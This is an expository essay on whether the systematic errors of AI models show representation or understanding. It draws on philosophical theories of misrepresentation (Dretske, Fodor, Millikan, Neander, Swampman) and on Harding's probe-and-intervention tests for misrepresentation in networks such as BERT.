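# Whether systematic errors by AI models show representation or understanding

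## The question and the terms it needs

Many of the mistakes AI models make are systematic errors, meaning wrong responses that recur predictably across a definable class of cases, unlike random slips. An image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, may repeatedly mistake one kind of object for another. A language model may give the same wrong answer to a whole family of questions. Researchers disagree about what these errors reveal. Some philosophers treat the ability to get things wrong as a mark of representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour because it stands for that thing, and can be correct or incorrect. Many critics of AI take the same errors as proof that the models have no such states.

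*The Model Says Walk* (2026) gives a recent example of a systematic error. It tested seven language models on prompts like this one: my car needs cleaning, the car wash is 100 metres away, should I walk or drive? Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to be there. Six of the seven models preferred walking on all six wordings of the question. Across three puzzles of the same design (the other two involved filling a tank and replacing a flat tyre), those six models got 9 of 108 prompts right, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of its 18 right. The error is very regular, but it is much less clear what it shows about the inside of the models.

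### A rope and a snake

In a simpler case, a system responds to a coiled rope as it does to a snake. The system could be a person walking on a path, an animal, or a classifier that prints the word "snake". *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) uses the human version, in which seeing a rope triggers someone's mental representation of a snake. At least three accounts are consistent with the system's response.

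Perhaps the system represents the rope as a snake. It then has an internal state with a content, which is what must be true for the state to be correct. Here the content is roughly "there is a snake", which is false because the object is a rope. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and it differs from having no representation at all.

Or perhaps the system is correctly detecting long thin things. In that case, nothing inside it is about snakes, and only an onlooker who wanted a snake detector would call its response a mistake. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya make this point with a network that seems to recognise old faces. If the network has really learned to detect wrinkles, a young face with painted wrinkles does not fool it, because the wrinkles are there and it has detected them.

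The remaining possibility is that the system reacts to a surface cue and represents nothing. A coiled outline triggers a withdrawal the way one falling domino topples the next. The second domino falls because the first did, and it makes the third fall, but Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya observe that saying the second domino represents the first explains nothing further.

All three accounts predict the same response to the rope, so the response cannot decide between them. They differ in what else they predict, such as whether the system expects the thing to move or corrects itself on a closer look. One reader of *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, proposes a test of this kind for an observer who gives the "horse" response to a cow in the dark. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse when the torch comes on, the response was a mistake.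 If the observer considers brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, the response may have meant "horse or cow at night" all along. Philosophers call the difficulty of ruling out such either-or contents the disjunction problem.

The same three accounts could explain the car-wash error. In *The Model Says Walk*, masking or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changes to the stated goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. The preference for walking also varied with distance along much the same curve as in a harmless control question about a coffee shop. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) describes the error as salience bias, in which an explicit number outweighs an unstated requirement. These results are good evidence about which cue matters, but they don't establish whether the models falsely represent the errand as possible on foot, correctly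 represent the trip as short but misuse that information, or just link small distances to the word "walk".

### Two claims about error

People often confuse two claims about error and representation. The possibility claim is that a state counts as a representation only if it could be wrong. The evidence claim is that when a system makes systematic errors, those errors are a reason to think it has representations.

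The possibility claim has wide support. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, hold that the capacity for error is what separates a representation from a mere causal effect or a reflex. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves the capacity for error off a list of conditions for representation, because misrepresentation and failure can occur separately. A traveller who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them. Whether or not this defeats the possibility claim, it is a reason for caution about the evidence claim, because a system can fail systematically while everything it represents is correct.

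The evidence claim does not follow from the possibility claim, because something can make errors without representing anything. Turing (1950) came close to this point in replying to an old objection to machine thought, that machines cannot make mistakes. He separated errors of functioning, which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, which arise only when the machine's output has a meaning attached to it. A machine that typed "0 = 1" over and over would commit errors of conclusion. Its errors would be perfectly systematic, but they would give no reason to think that the machine represents numbers, because the people who read the output supply the standard by which it is false.

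The same worry applies to a classifier that labels a raccoon "cat". The label is wrong by the users' standard, but that doesn't settle whether it is wrong by any standard of the classifier's own. Many philosophers look for such a standard in function, which is what a state or system is supposed to do, as fixed by selection, training, design or use. Theories on which content depends on function are called teleosemantic.

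Bielecka and Miłkowski defend the evidence claim in *Representationalism and Rationality*, using cases like that of Alice, a student waiting at a stop for a bus to the university. The operator cancelled the bus the day before, so waiting will not get her there. Either she is irrational or she is wrong about her situation. She is rational, so she must be wrong about it, and to be wrong about it she must represent it. The argument is valid, but it assumes that Alice pursues her goals sensibly, and whether a language model does so is part of the dispute. Bielecka and Miłkowski themselves say that positing misrepresentation already presupposes a capacity to represent. An error is therefore better evidence about what a representing system has got wrong than about whether the system represents at all.

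Misrepresentation can also occur without any sign in behaviour. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, takes seriously the possibility that nothing in the world is coloured. Colour experience would then be false every time and in the same way, but people would still sort ripe fruit from unripe.

### How the models learn

The systems are artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the result on. During training, developers feed in an example, a loss function measures how badly the network did, and an algorithm shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After millions or billions of rounds, the network does the task well.

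For a language model the basic task is to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to estimate

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model gives "be" a high probability. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies and on human rankings of its answers, which turns a text-completion engine into a chatbot.

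An image classifier takes the colour and brightness values of pixels as input. It usually trains on pictures that people have labelled, and its loss falls as it gives more probability to the right label. The labels don't specify what makes an animal a dog, so the network can lower its loss by using any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label, whether that is the shape of the animal or the grass behind it.

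While a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers. The list at one internal point for one input is called an activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training, so if a network has a state that stands for snakes, researchers would look for it in the activations. They read activations with small classifiers called probes, and test their role through interventions, in which they deliberately change an activation to see how the output changes.

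The word "representation" causes much confusion here. Engineers tend to call almost any activation a representation, and in that sense every neural network has representations and there is nothing to argue about. Yetman, like Millière and Buckner, wants a stricter notion, on which a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information.

The training task also does not settle whether a model can represent or reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens, and so cannot do either. The training objective shaped the model, but a complete account of what the model now does would have to explain how it makes its predictions. Low loss does not guarantee representation either.

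### Pattern matching

The standard alternative to representation is pattern matching. A system that only matches patterns produces outputs from stored associations between surface features, without states that stand for what those features indicate. The term covers two rather different models.

A look-up table is a list that pairs each input with an output, so a system can answer by finding the input and returning its pair. Yetman gives the example of a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. It is always right within that range but has no answer for 13 × 12. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a look-up machine, now called Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges. A table can in principle reproduce any finite set of correct answers, so a good test score alone never rules one out.

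Language models are not literally Blockheads. They memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Yetman also cites an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts of the board game Othello with a quarter of the game tree missing. On ordinary games, which included lines of play from the missing quarter, 99.98 per cent of the model's moves were legal, a result that would hardly be possible with a table of remembered games.

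The more plausible model is a learned association between surface features. It works without a stored copy of the input, as long as the input resembles something in the training data. Millière and Buckner's examples include a network that maps a certain distribution of pixel values to the label DOG and a language model that has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Such associations extend to new cases that resemble the old ones, but they produce errors when the resemblance is misleading.

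Yetman describes a toy translation program that sorts English words by their pairs of letters. When it first receives "kitty", it finds that the letter pairs overlap most with those of "kitten" and correctly outputs *chaton*, the French for kitten. It would presumably also output *chaton* the first time it received "mitten" or "bitten". The letter pairs fully explain this systematic error. Yetman argues that even this program has representations, because its groupings stand for features of the input. That may be so, but then the groupings stand for spellings. Nothing in the program stands for kittens, just as nothing in the detector of long thin things stands for snakes. A system can therefore match patterns with respect to animals while representing letters, so the useful question is always what specifically a state represents.

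In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) use "pattern matching" more broadly, to cover any response cued by the full concrete content of a problem, including background knowledge. They argue that people reason this way much of the time, and they find both abstract and content-sensitive representations in language models. A system can match patterns in this broad sense and also have representations.

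### A mind at work, or a mimic exposed

The view that errors can show representation or understanding starts from the fact that some mistakes are systematic. Someone who mistakes ropes and garden hoses for snakes, but never teacups, shows how they sort objects. More careful versions of the view count only errors that the system could discover for itself. Jerry Fodor, whom Bielecka and Miłkowski quote, compared Macbeth, who startles at a dagger that is not there, with a frog that snaps at pellets as if they were flies. Both make mistakes, but only Macbeth is in a position to find out. Mark Bickhard went further and made error detection a test that any naturalistic theory of representation must pass.

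The opposing view takes errors as evidence that a model is only mimicking a capacity. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this argument the robustness strategy and illustrate it with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The natural conclusion is that the student memorised the questions or cheated. Likewise, a model with some capacity should succeed at all the tasks for which that capacity is enough. The model fails some of them, often after a trivial change of wording, so the capacity is no longer the best explanation even of its successes. This is a reasonable form of argument, and it lowers confidence that the model has the capacity without claiming to prove that it doesn't. It works only if no equally good explanation of the failures is compatible with the model having the capacity.

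These two camps disagree less directly than they seem to, because the first argues mainly that models have representations, and the second mainly that they lack general abilities such as reasoning or understanding. A system might represent snakes, and misrepresent ropes as snakes, without understanding anything about reptiles.

### From a pattern of errors to a mind

The full inference goes from patterned errors to an internal state that explains them, from that state to representation, from representation to understanding, and from understanding to mentality. Each step needs its own argument, because it can fail even when the earlier steps succeed.

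A pattern of errors can come from the format of a model's input and need not point to any interesting internal state. For example, language models had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". As Grzankowski and colleagues explain, the model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. They compare the failure to a limit of perception, not of thought.

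An internal state may explain the errors without representing anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age that the tree has no use for. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that researchers may be able to decode information from a network that makes no robust use of it. Even calling a response an error requires an assumption about what the system is for. According to *Use and usability* (2026), a response to a face-like object counts as misrepresenting it as a face only if we assume, for instance, that faces matter more to the organism than things that look like them.

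Understanding is a connected grasp of a subject that supports explanation, use in new cases and correction. A single accurate representation is not enough, and accounts differ on what else is needed. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) holds that understanding requires an internal model that captures some of the regularities of a domain and systematically yields adequate predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees, and the paper's "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems often have it, but in fragments that are rarely fully general. If that is right, a systematic error may occur where one fragment ends, and would not show that the system lacks understanding everywhere else.

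Mentality means having mental states such as beliefs or perceptions, and does not by definition include consciousness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that language models have functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack unified beliefs, intentions and conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate matters, so on their approach evidence of representation alone does not establish mentality.

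These steps do not form a strict order, though. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that on a very permissive theory of belief even a chess computer has beliefs, and few people would say that it understands much. They would attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to a language model on fairly modest grounds, but would require far more before attributing conscious experience to it. How much we could learn about a mind from an error therefore depends on which mental state is in question.

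## Why theories of representation require the possibility of error

According to the possibility claim, a state counts as a representation only if it could be wrong. Under the most natural theory of how states get their content, however, error is impossible.

### If a state means whatever causes it

Smoke means fire because fire causes smoke, and perhaps a state in someone's head means "snake" because snakes cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the simplest version of this idea the crude causal theory. On this theory, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if every occurrence of R is caused by the presence of an F.

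Now suppose that a coiled rope triggers the state R. Because a snake did not cause this occurrence, R cannot mean "snake". It could still mean "snake or rope", but that is true of the rope, so R is not mistaken. The same happens with a garden hose or a stick. Each apparent error adds to what R means, so R is never wrong.

The philosopher Fred Dretske built his theory on a stricter relation, which he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C only if C really obtains and, given certain background conditions,

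P(C | R) = 1.

A state cannot indicate something that is not the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Colleen, whose spots mean that she has measles. The spots can mean this only if she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing even when she is healthy. Dretske's problem of misrepresentation is to explain, using only natural facts, how a state could mean something false, as the sentence can.

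Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem presents the same difficulty in terms of content. A theory must explain why the state means "snake" and not "snake or rope". The problem also arises without mistakes. A drug, an electrode, or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" might set off someone's "dog" state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a person who thinks of dogs on hearing that question has no false belief, but a theory still has to explain why the state doesn't mean "dog or question about Fido".

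An obvious repair is to say that the state means only what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light, when only snakes trigger it. Fodor replied that even if the state means "snake" in good light, this doesn't explain why it still means "snake" at dusk, when ropes trigger it too.

Dretske suggested in 1981 that a mental state's content is fixed during a learning period. A teacher trains a pupil to respond to snakes, and once training ends, any response to something else is an error. But if a rope had turned up on the last day of training, it would have triggered the same state, so the pupil may just as well have learned "snake or rope". We could say that the teacher meant the pupil to learn "snake", but then the theory relies on the teacher's thoughts having content, and content is what the theory was supposed to explain.

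Image classifiers make this exchange less hypothetical. Their training has a definite end, which answers Fodor's other complaint that nobody can say when a child has finished learning a word. A picture of a rope labelled "rope" in the training set would have raised the loss and shifted the weights. But the label records what the people who labelled the picture had in mind, so what counts as an error still depends partly on the teacher's intentions.

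*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises the disjunction problem against a popular form of evidence about neural networks. Researchers compare two models by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. Larger and better models tend to agree more, and some researchers conclude that the models are converging on the structure of reality. But if two classifiers both respond to ropes as they do to snakes, they will agree very well, and we can't tell from their agreement whether either model's state means "snake" or "snake or rope". The paper also cites Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the reported agreement disappeared once they controlled for the extra chance correlations that larger models make possible.

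### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, starts from the thought that ropes trigger the "snake" state only because snakes do. Call the state X. It means "snake" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that snakes cause X.
2. If anything else causes X, its power to do so depends on the power of snakes to do so, and the dependence doesn't run the other way.
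3. The dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how X came about.

If snakes stopped triggering X, ropes would stop too, because a rope triggers X only when it is mistaken for a snake. But if ropes stopped triggering X, say because the observer learned to notice frayed ends, snakes would still trigger it. So X means "snake" and is false of the rope. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell came to cause salivation only because food already did, but that doesn't make salivation a thought about food.

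The main difficulty is explaining why the dependence should hold at all. X is a physical event, such as the firing of certain brain cells, and many things could cause it even if snakes did not. An electrode could do so directly, which violates the second condition. For ropes, the obvious explanation of the dependence is that X means "snake" and people mistake ropes for snakes. But Fodor needed the dependence to explain why X means "snake", so this explanation is circular.

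Another problem arises if a classifier's "snake" state responds to coiled outlines. Snakes then trigger the state only because they look coiled, but coiled outlines would still trigger it if snakes stopped looking coiled. By Fodor's conditions, the state therefore means "coiled outline", and the classifier is right when a coiled rope triggers it.

### The frog and the pellet

Teleosemantic theories base the standard of correctness on function, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it secretes none, because natural selection favoured pineal glands that secreted it. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something, so it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

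Fred Dretske saw a problem with using a state's function to define error, which he illustrated with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them towards magnetic north, which in their waters also means down, into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. If the function of the magnets is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, the bacteria have made a mistake. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they haven't, because the bar magnet changed that field. The bacteria's evolutionary history fits both descriptions of the function, so it doesn't settle whether they made a mistake.

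Ruth Millikan chooses between such descriptions by looking at how the organism uses the state. A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are mostly flies but might be pellets that an experimenter throws. Millikan would separate the system that produces the signal (the frog's vision) from the system that consumes it (the mechanism that drives the tongue). The consumer's function, for her, is to feed the frog, since that is why such mechanisms spread. When the mechanism fed frogs in the past, it could do so only because the signal corresponded to food at that place and time. On her account, the signal therefore means "frog food here, now", and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

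The frog's signal need not have been reliable, as long as it matched food often enough for frogs to benefit. Mann and Pain (2021) use the same point in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* to answer the objection that adding a function to a correlation produces nothing true or false. A correlation summarises how signals and conditions have actually occurred together. For Millikan, a signal's content is the condition it is supposed to match for its receiver to do its job, and a particular signal can fail to match that condition.

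Karen Neander argued instead that the frog's signal means "something small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet. She held that a sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to. Frog vision responds to size, darkness and movement. It is not sensitive to nutritional value, and natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The signal can still be false, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus, a part of the brain, snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

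Neander's theory also has to explain why the frog's signal doesn't just mean a pattern of light on the retina, since the frog responds to that too. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea argues that what explains a system's success at a task determines the content of its internal states. The system must produce some outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to survival must have stabilised that outcome. The system's internal states must also stand in relations to the world that it can exploit to produce the outcome. Because learning counts, the theory applies to trained networks more easily than a theory that requires evolution.

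A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski shows how Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. Colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that makes them enjoy the sight of red. They climb a hill each morning to see it, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them from the snorf. On Millikan's theory the new state means roughly "no snorf here", even in a kimu that has never met a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory it means "red", which is the more natural answer. Millikan accepts what her theory implies and points out that animals must somehow represent properties they cannot see, such as being nutritious.

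Both sides agree about the frog's behaviour, brain and ancestry, so more observations of the frog would not settle the dispute. They disagree about which part of its evolutionary history determines what it represents, and so about whether snapping at a pellet is an error. Neander argued that the contents she proposes are the ones that scientific explanations of frog vision need, which seems a better kind of argument than intuitions about frogs. Others, such as Karl Bergman, accept that there may be no precise answer for an animal this simple.

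All of these theories have trouble with errors that are too regular. Mendelovici argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for a state that reliably misrepresents, as colour experience would if nothing were coloured. On Millikan's theory, a signal gets its content from past occasions when it matched the world and the match helped, so a signal that had never matched would not have that content and could not be in error about it. In AI models, therefore, the more uniform an error is and the earlier in training it began, the easier it is to redescribe as a correct response to something else.

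### Misrepresentation, malfunction and no representation

John Haugeland objected to teleosemantic theories because they can make misrepresentation look like just another breakdown. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. When a healthy bird rejects a rare harmless yellow one, nothing in the bird has broken, so Haugeland thought biology gives no reason to call the response a mistake.

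Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, disagrees that misrepresentation requires malfunction. A bird that treats yellow as a sign of poison misrepresents a harmless yellow butterfly even though nothing in the bird has malfunctioned. Her other example is someone who falls on the steps while leaving the house. An optical illusion may make the twelve steps look like ten, so that the person misrepresents them despite having healthy eyes. Arthritis may instead cause the fall even though the person saw every step correctly, which is malfunction without misrepresentation. A sudden neural accident that causes double vision would involve both.

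The same distinctions apply to a classifier that labels a rope "snake". If a hardware fault has corrupted its weights, it has malfunctioned, whatever its states represent. If it is working as training left it and has a state that means "snake", it has misrepresented the rope. If none of its states represent anything, the label is false only by our standard.

Toribio reserves the term "cognitive error" for something more demanding. Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St Louis, yet he says that St Louis is larger than London. Unlike the bird, he could have avoided the mistake using what he already knew, and we can ask him for his reasons. Toribio thinks that teleosemantics can explain the bird's mistake but not yet Joe's. Donald Davidson went further and held that a believer must have the concept of error.

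### Swampman

Davidson also supplied the best-known objection to theories on which the content of a mental state depends on its history. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, called Swampman, who talks so much like Davidson that his friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so on the standard theories his parts have no functions and his brain states have no content. This implies that he cannot be right or wrong about anything, which many people find absurd.

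Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is mistaken. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, even though such water is impossible. A Swampman with thoughts may likewise be imaginable but impossible. Shea gives history less weight. According to Landau and Keren, he replies that Swampman has no settled content when he appears, but acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings and feedback stabilises some of his responses.

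Unlike Swampman, a trained model has a history of training. A network that got the same weights by accident is a harder case. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before people use it, so this network would not learn from feedback as Swampman does. Shea also accepts functions that come from design, so somebody could give the network functions by adopting it for a purpose. If nobody did, only the trained model could be mistaken, even though both would give identical answers.

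### What makes an output wrong for a model

Suppose a language model receives the words "The only man-made structure visible from the Moon is" and adds "the Great Wall of China". The sentence is false, since nobody can see the wall from the Moon. Whether the model has made an error depends on the norm we apply.

One candidate is predicting the next word. To keep the arithmetic easy, treat the continuation as a single word, and imagine that 70 per cent of the training texts with this opening go on to name the wall and 30 per cent go on to say "nothing". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever came next. If the model gives the wall a probability of 0.7 and "nothing" 0.3, its average loss is

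−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

If the model gives the wall only 0.01 and "nothing" 0.99, its average loss is about 3.23, more than five times as high. By this norm, a model that produces the false sentence succeeds, and one that favoured the truth would be in error. This is why a speaker in *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I* says that a language model asserting something false is not misrepresenting by its own standard. He compares it to a false statement in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only through its readers.

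Pleasing the human raters who rank a chatbot's answers is a different goal. The sentence about the wall succeeds if the raters believe it and fails if they look it up. Its truth matters only as far as the raters notice it, whereas a frog that eats pellets goes hungry whether or not anyone is watching. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, treats this difference as an objection to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory became credible as an account of organisms that had to feed and flee, but training selects language models for linguistic adequacy, and they get their connection to the world from the raters.

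If the designers' purpose sets the standard, whether the sentence about the wall is an error depends on the product. It is a failure in an assistant that answers factual questions, but may be exactly right in a program that writes lines for a gullible character in a novel. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers have constructed, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious members of that class. On this account too, whether the sentence is a good example depends on what the makers treat as appropriate.

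Truth about the world is the simplest standard to apply, because people's approval doesn't make a false sentence true. The dispute is over whether that standard applies to any state of the model. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) treats this as an open empirical question. Many models take in and produce only text, yet the relations among their activations partly mirror relations among things such as colours, places and dates. Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find, and that one may be a by-product of a correspondence with something else. They could make a state represent something in the world only if the model uses them in a way that explains its success at a task.

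### Training history or present use

Two proposals from 2026 give opposite answers about where the norm comes from. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* derives it from the history of selection. It concludes that a pre-trained model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning, the later training on chosen examples and human judgements, redirects them towards human beliefs expressed in texts and annotations. On this account, the sentence about the wall need not involve misrepresentation, since many people believe it. An invented book title that nobody has heard of would be a better candidate for misrepresentation.

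*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* bases functions on present use. An AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A component of the system gets its own function from what it contributes to that function, even if the engineers don't know about it. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so the minerals had the function of forming those plates. Similarly, if a component of a question-answering system has the function of carrying information about P and fails to do so, it misrepresents.

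The case of the accidental network supports the view that deployment sets the norm for error. If a company used it to answer questions, the network's false answers would be errors from the first day. The historical account supplies no norm here, because it derives norms from selection and the network was never selected. The deployment view also fits a common aim of researchers who study the insides of models, to find out why a system fails at its current job.

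A model with two uses is a harder case for the deployment view. Suppose the same weights run in a factual assistant and in a tool for writing fiction, and the same activation produces the sentence about the wall in both. If deployment fixes content, the activation may misrepresent in one and not in the other, although nothing inside the model differs. On the historical account, its content is the same in both, as it should be if that content is to explain why the model produces the sentence. The mistake is also easier to predict from how often the training texts repeat the myth than from the company's wish for true answers.

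A wrong answer from the whole system also doesn't show that one of its parts misrepresented something. Suppose that a component helps the assistant answer factual questions by tracking what people usually write, which works because what people write is usually true. Then its deployment function is to carry information about what people write. It did this correctly in the case of the wall, so it didn't misrepresent anything, even though the assistant's answer was wrong. The frog example has the same structure, with small dark things corresponding to common phrases and food to truth. On the deployment view, showing that the component misrepresented the wall would require evidence that it contributes to right answers by carrying information about walls and what can be seen from the Moon.

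The deployment view also makes correctness depend on what people intend. That is acceptable for an artefact, but it doesn't make the sentence wrong for the model independently of us. If a propagandist deployed the model to spread the myth, a true answer would be the error. The historical account bases the norm on the model's own past, but according to the 2026 argument, that norm concerns word statistics and human beliefs.

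That result depends on the kind of training, though. Developers also train some models on tasks whose outcomes a program can check, such as whether a piece of code runs. With this training, a state that matched the code's actual behaviour could help explain why the model succeeded, whatever people believed about the code. A false prediction about the code could then be an error by a standard that comes from the model's own training. Experiments on a particular model's activations are needed to test whether it has such a state, and Jacqueline Harding has proposed criteria for them.

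## Testing whether an error comes from a misrepresentation inside the network

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that the language model BERT, trained to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, as in "she waltzes". That would be a misrepresentation inside the network. But BERT may instead have correctly classified "waltzes" as a noun and rejected the sentence because "danced" rarely has an object. Both explanations lead to the same wrong answer, so telling them apart requires evidence from the model's activations.

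### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding divides a network at some chosen point. The layers before that point turn an input s into an activation h(s), and the layers after it turn the activation into an output. A task supplies the inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Suppose that Z is a property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word. The activations at the chosen point represent Z if they meet three criteria:

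1. Information: the activations carry information about Z.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z.

Harding draws the criteria from existing theories, including Shea's, and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. The criteria distinguish misrepresentation from having no representation. If BERT's activations carry no information about parts of speech, BERT does not represent them and can't have misrepresented "waltzes". If the activations usually distinguish nouns from verbs, but the activation for "waltzes" looks like those for verbs, then that activation may be a misrepresentation.

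To test for information, researchers train a probe that takes an activation and gives a probability to each label, here "noun" and "verb". They train it on words whose part of speech they know and then measure its average loss on new words. The information that the activations carry about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. The probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information. To take invented numbers, if nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A probe with an expected loss of 0.20 nats then shows that the activations carry at least 0.49 nats about the difference.

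To test whether the network uses an activation's information about Z, Harding proposes an "ablate" intervention, which edits the activation so that it carries less of that information. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.9 before the edit and 0.5 after it, the uncertainty of its output rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. If the network's answer gets worse, the network was using the information. Researchers would need to run this test on sentences the network handles well, because erasing a misleading activation could improve the answer.

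Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode an activation, so the probe is only a stand-in for them. Harding therefore requires the uncertainty to rise for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. If the later layers are linear, for example, the probes should be linear too.

An edit can also change more than researchers intend, because the same activation carries information about many properties. Suppose BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" for the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us". Researchers erase the information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and the preference disappears. But the edit may also have damaged information about which words belong together, and that alone could explain the result.

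Harding's control condition is meant to exclude such side effects. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a probability distribution q is from another distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) ln [p(z) / q(z)].

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same, and otherwise positive. For every other property Y, a probe for Y should give almost the same probabilities before and after the edit a:

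D(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0,

where g_Y is the probe for Y.

### Correcting "waltzes"

Harding tests for misrepresentation with a "correct" intervention. The edit must meet the control condition and move the probes for Z closer to the truth. If p_Z is the true distribution over the labels, this means that

D(p_Z ‖ g_Z(a(h(s)))) < D(p_Z ‖ g_Z(h(s))).

The activation misrepresents Z if this edit improves the network's output.

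In the example, "waltzes" is certainly a noun, so p_Z gives "noun" a probability of 1, and the divergence is −ln of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". If the probe gives "noun" 0.2 and "verb" 0.8 before the edit, the divergence is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61 nats. If it gives "noun" 0.9 after the edit, the divergence falls to about 0.11 nats. A probe for the part of speech of "danced" should still give "verb" almost the same probability as before, and the outputs of probes for anything else that might affect the verdict should also barely change.

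Harding suggests finding such an edit by gradient descent, the method that trains networks, but applied to the activation and not to the weights. An algorithm changes the activation in small steps to reduce

L_CE(p_Z, g_Z(h′)) + Σ λ_Y L_CE(g_Y(h), g_Y(h′)),

where h is the original activation, h′ is the edited one, and L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as a probe's output moves away from its target. The left-hand term pulls the probe for Z towards the truth. The sum penalises any change in the probes for other properties, and each λ_Y sets how much a particular property matters.

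If the probability BERT gave to "grammatical" rose from 0.3 to 0.8 after the edit, this would be good evidence that a misrepresentation of "waltzes" helped cause the error. A rise from 0.30 to 0.35 would also satisfy the definition, even though BERT would still classify the sentence as ungrammatical. The misrepresentation would then be real, but other factors would explain most of the error.

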